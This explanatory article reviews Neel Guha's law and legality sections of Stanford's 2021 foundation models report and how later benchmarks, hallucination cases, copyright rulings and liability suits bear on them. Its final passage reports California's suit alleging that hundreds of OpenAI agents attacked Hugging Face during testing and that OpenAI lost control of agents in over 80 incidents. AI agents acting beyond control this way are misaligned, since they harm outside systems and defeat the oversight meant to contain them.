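# Neel Guha and the law sections of Stanford's 2021 report on foundation models

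## What was the Stanford report, and which parts did Neel Guha help write?

Neel Guha is a computer scientist and legal scholar at Columbia Law School. As a student at Stanford University, he contributed to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a long survey of artificial intelligence that introduced the term "foundation model". The survey used the term for systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model that could attempt many different tasks. Other researchers soon disputed the term.

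The survey (from here on, the report) has 26 sections, and Guha is credited on two of them. Section 3.2, "Law", covers what foundation models could do in legal work. Section 5.4, "Legality", covers how US law may constrain, permit or protect the models. Below, "the law section" refers to 3.2 and "the legality section" to 5.4.

### Guha's training

Guha earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Stanford in 2018 and a master's in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University a year later. In *Neel Guha*, a 2026 profile from Columbia Law School, he recalls coming to law through a civil rights course that he took to meet a degree requirement during an undergraduate semester in Washington. He also recalls a later Carnegie Mellon lecture on algorithmic fairness, the study of how to define and reduce unfairness in automated decisions. The lecturer showed a machine learning equation on one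 slide and the words "disparate impact" on the next. Disparate impact is the legal term for a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more than others. Guha returned to Stanford to study both law and computer science.

Guha's curriculum vitae (2026) dates the start of his law degree to 2020 and of his doctorate in computer science to 2021. He was therefore in his first year of law school when work on the report began, and had just started the doctorate when it came out. He had been a fellow since 2019 at RegLab, a Stanford research group that works on regulation and government. In 2021 he and four colleagues published CaseHOLD, a study of training language models on legal text, and three of those colleagues also worked on both of his sections of the report. He also contributed to a Stanford white paper on a National Research Cloud, a plan for public computing power that the report mentions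 as one way to narrow the gap in resources between universities and the large technology companies.

Guha received his law degree in 2026 and joined Columbia as an associate professor on 1 July 2026. His first course there is torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. According to the profile, he was expected to finish his doctorate in September 2026. He lists his thesis title as "Insights from Law for Building and Evaluating AI Systems".

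### From an informal group to 26 sections

In March 2021 some Stanford students, faculty and researchers formed an informal group focused on these models. From the beginning it included people who wanted to use the models in medicine or law, and others who worried about ethics or economics. In their discussions they found that they shared little knowledge. Some did not know how the technology worked, while others did not know how industry built it or how to think about its ethical problems. The existing literature covered only parts of the subject, and the report was meant to fill those gaps. Bommasani and colleagues call writing it "an experiment", and much of the report surveys other people's work.

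The group grew into the Center for Research on Foundation Models, a new part of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI). Stanford HAI presented the 200-page report when it announced the center. In October, Bommasani and Liang's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021) also looked back on a workshop and a wide range of reactions.

The 26 sections fall into four parts:

| Part | Sections | Subjects |
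|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 6 | language, vision, robotics, reasoning, interaction, philosophy of understanding |
| Applications | 3 | healthcare, law, education |
| Technology | 11 | from model design, training and data to security, safety and interpretability |
| Society | 6 | inequity, misuse, environment, legality, economics, ethics of scale |

Law thus appears twice in the report, among the applications and among the effects on society. Bommasani and colleagues chose healthcare, law and education as "foundational pillars of our society", but concede that foundation models were as likely to affect fields they left out, including finance and the natural sciences. The two sections Guha helped write are short. The law section takes up about eight of the roughly 160 pages before the references, and the legality section about three.

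### What a foundation model is

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that its builders or others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The two stages are called pretraining and adaptation, and GPT-3 is an example of both.

In pretraining, OpenAI gave the model a very large body of text and trained it to predict the next word from the words before it. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything by hand. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, and it makes training on such a scale affordable. As the model repeats this exercise, training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2.

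Adaptation fits the trained model to a particular use. With GPT-3 this can be as simple as writing a prompt, a description of the task in ordinary language. If the user adds a handful of solved examples, the method is called few-shot learning. The model's parameters don't change. According to Bommasani and colleagues, GPT-3 did "a passable job" this way on many tasks OpenAI had never explicitly trained it to do. They call this emergence, meaning that the behaviour arises from training without anyone having designed it or, in this case, expected it.

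The other common way to adapt a foundation model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on material closer to the task. OpenAI made Codex, a model that writes computer code, from GPT-3, and the software platform GitHub then built its programming assistant Copilot on Codex. In this example, OpenAI is the provider, which builds the foundation model, and GitHub is the application developer, which builds a product on it.

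Bommasani and colleagues divide the same chain into five stages: people create data, somebody selects and cleans it, a provider trains a model, a developer adapts it, and a product reaches the public. A different organisation may be in charge at each stage. This supply chain poses a legal problem, because a person harmed by the product has to work out which of these organisations to hold responsible, and the provider may never have foreseen the use in question.

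A footnote in the law section defines foundation models more loosely, as any self-supervised pretrained model that people use to adapt quickly to new contexts with little labelled data. This definition doesn't mention broad training data, so read literally it includes a model trained only on court opinions. The law section also discusses further pretraining on legal text as a promising approach. Its claims about "foundation models" are therefore partly about fairly specialised systems, not only about GPT-3 and similar models.

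### Homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues explain why these models matter mainly with two terms, emergence and homogenization. Homogenization means that more and more applications rely on the same few methods, and eventually on the same few models. They trace it back about thirty years. Machine learning let many applications use the same general algorithm, deep learning let them use the same neural network design from around 2010, and foundation models let them share the trained model itself. By 2021, almost all of the best language systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT, RoBERTa, BART and T5, and Google's search engine, which had four billion users, relied on BERT for one of its signals.

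Sharing a model is attractive because an improvement to it can benefit everything built on it, but a defect can spread just as widely. Suppose three firms use the same model to build a contract checker, a telephone help line for tenants and a search tool for court clerks, and the model handles some dialect of English badly. All three products start out with that weakness, though none of the firms introduced it. A court that replaces one product with a competitor's may get the same fault again.

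The report is not quite consistent about how strictly adapted models inherit a foundation model's defects. In the abstract, Bommasani and colleagues write that the defects pass to all the models adapted from it, but a few pages later they write that AI systems "might" inherit the same biases. When describing adaptation, they also allow that a developer can add rules and filters, so that a model capable of producing toxic text may be tolerable inside a well-designed product.

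The weaker claim seems right. A shared model makes shared defects likely, but developers can repair or screen out some of them if they know what to look for. When a model's abilities emerge without anyone designing them one by one, nobody, including the provider, has a full list of its defects. That is why Bommasani and colleagues regard the combination of emergence and homogenization as riskier than either alone.

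### Who wrote the two sections

Seven people signed the law section, in this order: Peter Henderson, Lucia Zheng, Jenny Hong, Neel Guha, Mark Krass, Julian Nyarko and Daniel E. Ho. Five of them also signed the legality section: Guha, Henderson, Zheng, Krass and Ho.

The law section is about using foundation models in law. It covers civil lawsuits, criminal justice and the work of government agencies, identifies places where a model could save money or widen access to legal help, and describes what the models of 2021 still lacked. The legality section is about how law constrains the models and occasionally protects them. It covers the collection and use of training data, liability when a model's output does harm, and legal protection for the output itself. The two subjects overlap when a government agency wants to use a model, and there the law section refers readers to the legality section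 for the agency's obligations. Both sections cover only the United States.

The short summary on the report's web page gives a slightly wrong idea of the legality section. In it, Bommasani and colleagues mention liability and protections but not training data, the section's opening topic, which involves web scraping, copyright and privacy.

The report does not explain the order of names in its bylines. On the front page most names run alphabetically, so Guha's place there does not indicate his role. The bylines of the two sections are not alphabetical. Guha is listed first of five on the legality section and fourth of seven on the other. In computer science the first name on a paper usually belongs to the person who did most of the work, so he may well have led the legality section, but he does not claim to have done so. In his curriculum vitae he describes himself as "Contributing Author"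 of both sections. That is his own account, but it matches the bylines.

According to the report's statement on authorship, Percy Liang, the Stanford computer scientist who directs the centre, conceived the report's framing and structure. He and Rishi Bommasani led the writing and gave guidance on individual sections, and Drew Hudson drew all the figures. The people listed at the head of each section wrote it, but Bommasani and colleagues add that many discussions ran across sections, so contributions generally came from a broader group, and that not all the authors hold all the views in the report. Guha's name on the front page therefore doesn't mean he agrees with everything in the other 24 sections, and no sentence in his own two can safely be credited to him alone.

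The report's requested citation for the legality section is "Bommasani et al., 2021, §5.4", which names none of the section's five authors. Citations will therefore understate how often people have drawn on Guha's sections, unless somebody counts them by section number.

### Did the text change later?

Bommasani and colleagues published the report on 16 August 2021 and later revised it. The copy on Stanford's site corresponds to the third version on the preprint server arXiv, and is easiest to tell from the first by its definition of a foundation model. The first version defined it as a model trained on "broad data at scale", which the revision changed to "broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)". The new wording names the usual training method without requiring it. Bommasani and colleagues also extended their defence of the name "foundation model".

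Guha's two sections seem to be unchanged in the later version. The law section still begins on page 59 and ends on page 67, where the education section begins. The legality section is the same length but begins on page 146 instead of 145, because the section on security and privacy grew by a page. From its passage on privacy law to its last line, the legality section in a later text matches the first version word for word, except that the footnote numbers are one higher. The same is true of the law section from its discussion of government agencies to its paragraph on long documents.

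The law section may contain a small correction elsewhere, but there is no sign that Guha and his colleagues revised their expectations after newer models appeared. It is therefore fair to judge both sections as forecasts made in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

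## What did the law section expect models to do for lawyers and courts, and was it right?

The law section starts from a shortage of legal help. The United States has more than 1.3 million lawyers, and legal services there bring in over $300 billion a year. Yet Bommasani and colleagues write that about 86% of low-income people with civil legal problems, such as evictions, debts and divorces, get inadequate legal help or none. People facing criminal charges may get an appointed lawyer, but in 2007, 73% of county public defender offices took in more cases per lawyer than the recommended maximum. The section's co-authors hoped that foundation models would make legal help cheaper and bring it to more people.

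They set no date for this. They wrote in 2021 that legal briefing and reasoning was "likely beyond the capabilities of current models" but looked possible in future. Because a forecast that loose is hard to get wrong, it is more useful to ask whether they picked the right uses and foresaw the right obstacles.

### The uses they proposed

Suppose a landlord refuses to return a tenant's deposit. Before the tenant sees a lawyer, a model could identify the legal issue from a plain-language account of the dispute and suggest what kind of action or lawyer would help. Researchers had already built a tool like this. The lawyer could then use a model to review the lease, or to translate documents and conversations if the tenant speaks little English.

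If the tenant sues, the model could help with legal research, suggest cases to cite and look for weak points in the brief, the written argument that each side gives the judge. Discovery comes next, when each side must give the other relevant documents. Lawyers had used simple machine learning to sort these documents for about a decade, but they had to label many examples by hand. A foundation model might need only a few labeled examples, or none.

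The law section also describes possible uses in the courtroom. A model could predict a judge's questions from the judge's published opinions, or check recordings of proceedings for signs that a defendant's race or dialect had affected the outcome. After the proceedings, it could help judges and their clerks weigh the claims, interpret statutes and catch obvious mistakes in a draft opinion.

The law section was more cautious about criminal law. It warned against rushing to use language models for risk scores, the ratings that some officials use in decisions such as parole, because the models could carry over bias from their training text. It preferred uses that check the criminal justice system. Researchers had already used pretrained models to find anomalous outcomes in parole hearings, and others had removed hints of a suspect's race from police reports before prosecutors decided on charges.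 The proposed uses for government agencies included sorting public comments on new rules, helping patent examiners and finding documents that citizens request.

### Why law looked like a good fit

The law section gave two reasons for expecting foundation models to do better than earlier systems. First, labelled examples in law are expensive, because often only lawyers can write them, and some of the data is too sensitive to share. A model that learns from a few examples avoids much of that cost. Second, legal decisions require knowledge of the whole history of past decisions, the part of it that is still good law, and the details of the case at hand. Pretraining could supply the general background, and the model could take in the facts of a particular case later.

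Their main evidence came from their own group's paper, *When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CaseHOLD, a set of 53,137 multiple-choice questions about court opinions. When American judges cite an earlier case, they often add a short note in parentheses that begins with "holding" and states what the earlier court decided. The researchers removed these notes and asked models to choose the right one from five options. The wrong options were real holdings from other cases, picked because their wording resembled the correct answer.

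They wanted to know whether pretraining on legal text helps, or whether general text is enough. They started with BERT, Google's language model, which had been trained on books and Wikipedia. They trained one version for twice as long on general text. They gave another the same amount of extra training on about 3.4 million US court decisions, and trained a third from scratch on those decisions, with a vocabulary built from legal text. Including the version with extra general training meant that longer training alone could not explain any better results from the legal versions.

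The researchers also ran the same models on two older tasks, which were to spot sentences that overrule an earlier case and potentially unfair clauses in online terms of service. The scores below are F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both wrong answers and missed ones.

| Model | Overruling | Terms of service | CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older neural network | 0.910 | 0.712 | 0.399 |
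| BERT | 0.958 | 0.722 | 0.613 |
| BERT, twice the general training | 0.958 | 0.773 | 0.623 |
| BERT plus court decisions | 0.963 | 0.750 | 0.680 |
| Court decisions only, legal vocabulary | 0.974 | 0.787 | 0.695 |

Legal pretraining helped most on CaseHOLD, which is hard and written in the language of court opinions. It made little difference to the overruling task, where judges tend to use words such as "overrule" and even the older network did well. On CaseHOLD, legal pretraining added 17.6 points when the model had a single labelled training example, and the gain shrank as examples were added. The best model still scored well below a law student, who got 94% on a pilot version of the questions.

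That supported the law section's claim that cheap unlabelled text can make up for missing labels, at least on one task. But later work relied less on specialised pretraining. When Guha and other researchers tested 20 language models in 2023, they found no public English-language legal model of the newer, larger kind. They gave general models written instructions and at most eight examples per task. The section's expectations for few-shot learning had proved right, but the case for training a special legal model had weakened.

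### The million-dollar Corolla

The co-authors gave GPT-3 a small problem in contract law to show how far it was from legal reasoning. Parties to a contract sometimes agree in advance on the sum that one will owe the other for breaking it, which lawyers call liquidated damages. American courts generally won't enforce the sum if it is high enough to work as a punishment.

GPT-3 correctly answered that such clauses are generally enforceable unless the sum is exorbitant or unconscionable. The co-authors then described a contract for a Toyota Corolla in which the seller owes the buyer $1 million if the car arrives late. GPT-3 answered that the buyer should get the full $1 million because the buyer had lost that much by not receiving the car, which confuses the penalty with the loss.

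In the last prompt, they stated the rule and called the sum "exorbitant", which left almost nothing to work out. GPT-3's answer still awarded the money, on the grounds that the amount was not exorbitant because the parties had set it themselves. That argument would make every such clause enforceable, since the parties always set the sum.

This failure is vivid, but it is a single exchange, and the co-authors report no repeated runs, other wordings or other contracts. Better evidence in the same section comes from a study of the US tax code by Nils Holzenberger and colleagues. Experts could turn the relevant tax rules into a logic program that calculated every taxpayer's liability correctly, but BERT could not reliably apply the same rules, even after pretraining on legal text.

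### Can models apply a rule now?

In *LegalBench*, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of reasoning much more broadly. They invited lawyers and legal scholars to submit tasks that were useful in practice or tested an interesting skill, and ended up with 162 tasks from 36 sources. They sorted these by the steps that American law students learn: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. Two further categories cover interpreting legal texts and understanding how an argument works.

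The results are now dated, but they show how quickly the Corolla problem faded. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are OpenAI's successors to GPT-3.

| Skill | Example | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Does a forum post raise a question of welfare law? | 60.9 | 82.9 |
| Rule recall | What must a group show to bring a class action? | 46.3 | 59.2 |
| Conclusion | Which body of law governs the sale of a bicycle? | 78.0 | 89.9 |
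| Application: free of errors | Explain that answer | 58.5 | 82.2 |
| Application: gives real analysis | Explain that answer | 44.2 | 79.7 |
| Interpretation | Does this clause allow an audit? | 72.6 | 75.2 |
| Rhetoric | Does this sentence define a term? | 66.7 | 79.4 |

In the conclusion tasks, the prompt includes the rule, much as the last Corolla prompt does, and GPT-4 averaged almost 90. A law-trained reader graded the explanations by hand, checking for both errors and reasoning, since a model can restate the rule and the facts without connecting them. Some mistakes were still basic, such as treating $50,000 as more than $75,000. GPT-4 was weakest at recalling rules from memory, which matters for the invented cases discussed below.

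LegalBench has its own gaps. Nearly three-quarters of its tasks involve interpreting documents, mostly contracts and merger agreements. It tests each step of reasoning separately, and every question has one correct answer, unlike much of a lawyer's work.

A later experiment by Stone, Salinas and colleagues, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, addressed that problem. Sixteen US law professors wrote 40 typical student questions about contract law and answered them. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, also answered the questions, according to the ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. The professors then compared answers without knowing who or what had written them. Guha and Julian Nyarko, who both worked on the law section, are among the study's co-authors.

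Law professors preferred AI answers to their peers' answers 75.33% of the time on average over 2,918 comparisons, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Law professors prefer AI over peer answers* (2026). They flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful, against 12.06% of their colleagues' answers. Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* reports that the researchers adjusted the AI answers to match the human ones in length and structure, so the AI answers did not win simply by being longer.

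This is strong evidence that models can explain contract law well in short answers, but weaker evidence about legal practice. Experts may prefer an answer that is inaccurate, although the harm flags support the same conclusion as their preferences. A tutor also doesn't have to find the facts or answer to a client, as a lawyer does. Still, GPT-3's failure on the Corolla problem is no longer representative of how well models can handle short problems in standard areas of law.

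### Finding the right law

The co-authors also worried about the length of legal documents, since a Supreme Court brief can run to 15,000 words and parole transcripts to hundreds of pages. This obstacle began to shrink early. Guha and colleagues left long documents out of LegalBench because most models could take in only a few pages when the project began, but by the time they published, they could point to models that took in much more.

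Finding the relevant law is harder. The law section warned that a model must retrieve the right cases and know which ones later courts have overruled. Developers now often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which connects a language model to a search engine over legal documents so that the model answers from what the search finds. Developers can then keep up with changes in the law by updating the documents instead of retraining the model, but this helps only if the search finds the right documents.

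Legal searches often fail because a client's story and the rule that decides it share few words. A search about Corollas delivered late might miss the leading case on penalty clauses if that case was about a building contract. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) built two datasets around this problem in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*. One pairs bar exam questions with passages that support the answer, in a collection of about 857,000 passages. The other has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law and about 1.8 million passages from state statutes.

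The researchers measured how much of the relevant material appeared in the first ten results. On the bar exam questions, a standard keyword search found 5% of it, and a neural search model found 7%. On a common set of general web questions, the same two methods scored 40% and 69%. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 write out the legal issues and possible rules before the search. This raised the bar exam scores by about 6 and 9 points, a large improvement on a very low base.

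Good search did not guarantee a good answer either. With retrieved statutes, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered about 72% of the housing questions correctly, about 24 percentage points more than without them. It struggled on the bar exam questions even when the researchers gave it the right passage. These were small models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The datasets also don't test whether a model can detect that a case has been overruled.

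### Invented cases

The law section was right about one danger. Its co-authors wrote that a model drafting a brief must not make up facts, and that lawyers could face sanctions for false statements. Less than two years later, in June 2023, a federal court in New York ruled in *Mata v. Avianca*, where a lawyer had used ChatGPT. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records ten fabricated cases in that dispute.

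Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. By late December 2025 it held an estimated 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal AI company Vaquill.

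The database covers only cases where a court dealt with the invented material in a decision. The number of filings with fake citations must be higher, as Charlotin acknowledges in a description that beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* reproduces. The count also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. It could rise even while the models improved, if people used them more or judges became more vigilant.

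Models connected to a legal database still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. It also describes a new court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited.

### Nobody has a good test for a brief

Guha, Zhang and colleagues use a dispute over one such tool as an example in *There is no free benchmark*, a perspective article published in July 2026. Academic researchers found that a Thomson Reuters research tool hallucinated on 33% of their questions, and the company replied that its own tests gave an error rate of 10%. Different questions might explain the gap, but the company did not publish enough about the questions it used for outsiders to check.

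The article reports no new experiment. It argues that the public knows too little about how commercial legal AI performs, and that the organizations able to find out have reasons not to. Vendors can choose tests that make their products look good, and law firms can treat what they learn as an advantage over rivals. Academics are more independent but often lack money and access to the products, while state regulators lack technical staff. Guha discloses that he previously consulted for CaseText, a legal research company.

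An advertised score can be true and still mislead if the test is easy. The company Paxton AI announced accuracy above 94% on what it called a Stanford hallucination benchmark. According to Guha and colleagues, the task was to decide whether one case explicitly overruled another, and programs that only check which words appear can do this almost perfectly. The older neural network in the CaseHOLD study had already scored 0.91 on a task of this kind.

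The article finds no public benchmarks for drafting briefs, marking up contracts or answering legal research questions. The 2021 law section had used the brief as its guiding example of what models might one day do. Five years on, models can write one, but there is still no shared way to measure how good it is. Cost is one reason. *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary annotators cost $15 to $30 an hour, while legal experts can charge more than $1,000. Foundation models were supposed to reduce the need for expensive labels in training, but the expense is now a problem for testing.

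The law section also raised the concern that the biggest firms would gain power because they hold the best data. Published opinions come from only a fraction of disputes, so a model trained on them may learn from an unrepresentative sample, while large firms keep records of many ordinary cases. Several of the co-authors tried to widen access with Pile of Law, a 256-gigabyte open collection of legal text that Guha lists among his 2022 publications. But client files remain confidential, and in 2026 Guha and his co-authors wrote that comprehensive access to US law still came from a few search companies. The concern about concentration was reasonable, though it applies to those companies as much as to law firms.

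### Has access to justice improved?

The 86% statistic that opens the law section comes from the Legal Services Corporation, a major provider of legal aid. Its next report, in 2022, put the figure at 92%, according to Hagan and Groff (2024) in *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap*. They describe the 92% as the share of substantial legal needs for which low-income Americans get too little help or none, whereas the law section presented the 86% as a share of people.

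The rise from 86% to 92% came too early to show the effect of ChatGPT and its successors. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know whether people who use the newer tools get help they would otherwise have gone without, and whether their cases turn out better. Lawyers who work faster might lower their prices for poor clients, or they might take on more work for clients who already pay.

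Some projects are meant for the people the law section had in mind. Stanford Law School describes one with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California, on letters that ask landlords to accommodate tenants with disabilities, for instance by allowing a service animal in a building that bans pets. Such letters can help a tenant avoid eviction, but they take time to write well. Because the task is narrow and a lawyer is available, it is a more plausible place to start than a complete brief.

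People without a lawyer face a greater risk from AI errors. Stanford HAI reports that David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, sees "massive access-widening potential" in AI but warns that hallucinations and bias do the most harm to low-income Americans. A tenant fighting an eviction alone may not know that a citation needs checking, and may not have the commercial database that a law firm can use to check it.

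## Which legal questions did the legality section raise, and how have they been answered?

If a tenant loses in court because of a chatbot's mistake, the tenant may want to sue the company that sold the chatbot or the one that trained its underlying model. In 2021 nobody could say whether either suit would succeed. This is one of about ten questions that Guha and his four co-authors raise in the legality section, most in a sentence or two.

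### Scraping

Providers collect much of their training text by scraping, which means using a program to copy web pages automatically. Many sites forbid this in their terms of service. The co-authors thought scraping might also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that makes it a crime to access a server "without authorization". Courts disagreed about how the Act and terms of service apply to scrapers, and the co-authors warned that strict limits on scraping would affect the diversity of training data.

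The legality section cites *Van Buren v. United States* in a footnote but doesn't explain it. The Supreme Court had decided the case two months before the report came out. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he could use for his job. The Court held that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because it covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse access they already have. In April 2022 a federal appeals court in California followed similar reasoning in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. The company hiQ had scraped public LinkedIn profiles, and the court thought the Act probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can open without a password.

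Later that year, though, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Meta lost a similar contract claim against the data company Bright Data in January 2024, because Meta's terms did not cover logged-out scraping. For those who scrape public pages, these cases make contract law a greater threat than the anti-hacking law, though a contract claim depends on whether the scraper agreed to the terms and what they cover.

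### Is training fair use?

Much of the scraped text is under copyright. A provider that copies it without permission needs a defence, and the usual one is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. The co-authors concentrated on the first, and reported that some scholars thought the legality of training would largely depend on whether courts found it "transformative". A transformative use adds something new, with a further purpose or different character, and does not substitute for the original.

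The Supreme Court made that test harder to pass in 2023. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, it held that a new meaning or message is not enough by itself when the copy serves much the same commercial purpose as the original.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on foundation models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. He analysed the two separately, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains. Anthropic later settled with a class of authors and publishers for $1.5 billion, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

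In the other case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, but they had produced no evidence of such harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). He thought that authors in other cases might win by showing that a model could flood the market with competing books. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce more competition. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the *Kadrey* authors asked for permission to appeal in 2026, arguing that courts had already reached different answers.

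The first appeal ruling came from a dispute about legal research. Ross Intelligence, a start-up building a legal search engine, needed many labelled examples, which the law section had described as expensive. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages from court opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters used thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, to write the questions. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law that Westlaw's editors place above an opinion.

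On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the trial court's finding that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose while aiming to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

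Ross's search engine returned only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, so the headnotes served only as training material. A provider therefore can't assume that training is lawful just because its product never reproduces the training data. The ruling's reach beyond that is uncertain. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists three differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's system did not generate text, headnotes are less creative than most books, and Ross competed more directly with the material's owner. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in other suits almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

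Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the ruling's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The criticism is somewhat persuasive for headnotes, because Westlaw's editors generally follow the wording of the opinions they summarize and must state the law accurately.

The next big decision may come from New York, where motions are pending before Judge Sidney Stein in a group of suits against OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief that training is not transformative, that a market for training licences already exists, and that knowingly using pirated copies should count heavily against fair use. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), which presents the technology industry's case, defends training as fair use and calls these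 suits the most important opportunity yet to resolve the issue. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported that the question was still open in early November 2026.

The scholars the co-authors cited were partly right. Both San Francisco judges found training highly transformative, and that mattered a great deal. But Anthropic's settlement followed a ruling against its pirated library, and the legality section's copyright paragraph doesn't consider whether using pirated copies makes a difference. The paragraph mentions market harm only when defining a transformative use.

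### When the output copies the original

Peter Henderson, the legality section's second author, expanded on its copyright paragraph with five colleagues in *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023). One of them was Mark Lemley. The section cites his earlier article with Bryan Casey for the view that fair use would depend on transformation.

Henderson and his colleagues mainly add a separate analysis of what models produce. They review US cases on text, code and visual art, along with hypothetical examples of products that might go beyond fair use. Their experiments showed that foundation models of the time could generate content that was not transformative. A court could therefore accept the training as fair use and still find that a particular output infringes.

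*Foundation Models and Copyright Questions* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief based on this work, recommends combining legal measures with technical ones. Henderson and colleagues write that "fair use is not a panacea" and ask policymakers to look for other ways to get creators fair pay and credit. The legality section makes no policy proposals of this kind.

### Can a model forget?

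Privacy law may give people a say over data about them that a provider has already used. The co-authors cite an Illinois law that lets individuals sue over improper use of fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data, and a class action against IBM under that law. They also ask whether a "right to be forgotten", such as the one in California's privacy law, would force providers to remove someone's data from a trained model. This is much harder than deleting a row in a database because training spreads each example's influence across the model's parameters, and the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without that example.

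The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had already gone further than requiring the deletion of individual records. In January 2021 it announced a settlement that required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the models it had developed from its users' photos. The legality section does not mention this settlement. In 2024 California amended its privacy law to clarify that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. The amendment strengthens the argument that deletion rights apply to models, but it doesn't specify how a provider should carry out a deletion.

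The Illinois law has proved expensive for companies that scrape photos of faces. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave people in Clearview AI's database a claim to 23% of the face recognition company's value.

### Who pays when a model does harm?

The co-authors expected courts to apply tort law to physical harm. They left open how courts would divide liability among the user, the application developer and the provider, and how they would judge the risks of a foundation model. Courts have since answered the liability question for some users, as judges sanction lawyers who file fake cases generated by a model, regardless of which company made it.

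The distinction between developer and provider came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, claiming that it had contributed to the technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and allowed Garcia to pursue Google as the maker of a component. Product liability law has long allowed similar claims; for example, someone injured by a car with faulty brakes can sometimes sue the company that made the brakes. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided how to divide responsibility.

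California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns harm that happened before any application developer was involved. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

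Attorney General Rob Bonta relies on two broad and familiar kinds of law. One is California's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, with a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The other is public nuisance, which covers interference with a community's shared rights. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

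California and OpenAI also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. In the complaint, quoted in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

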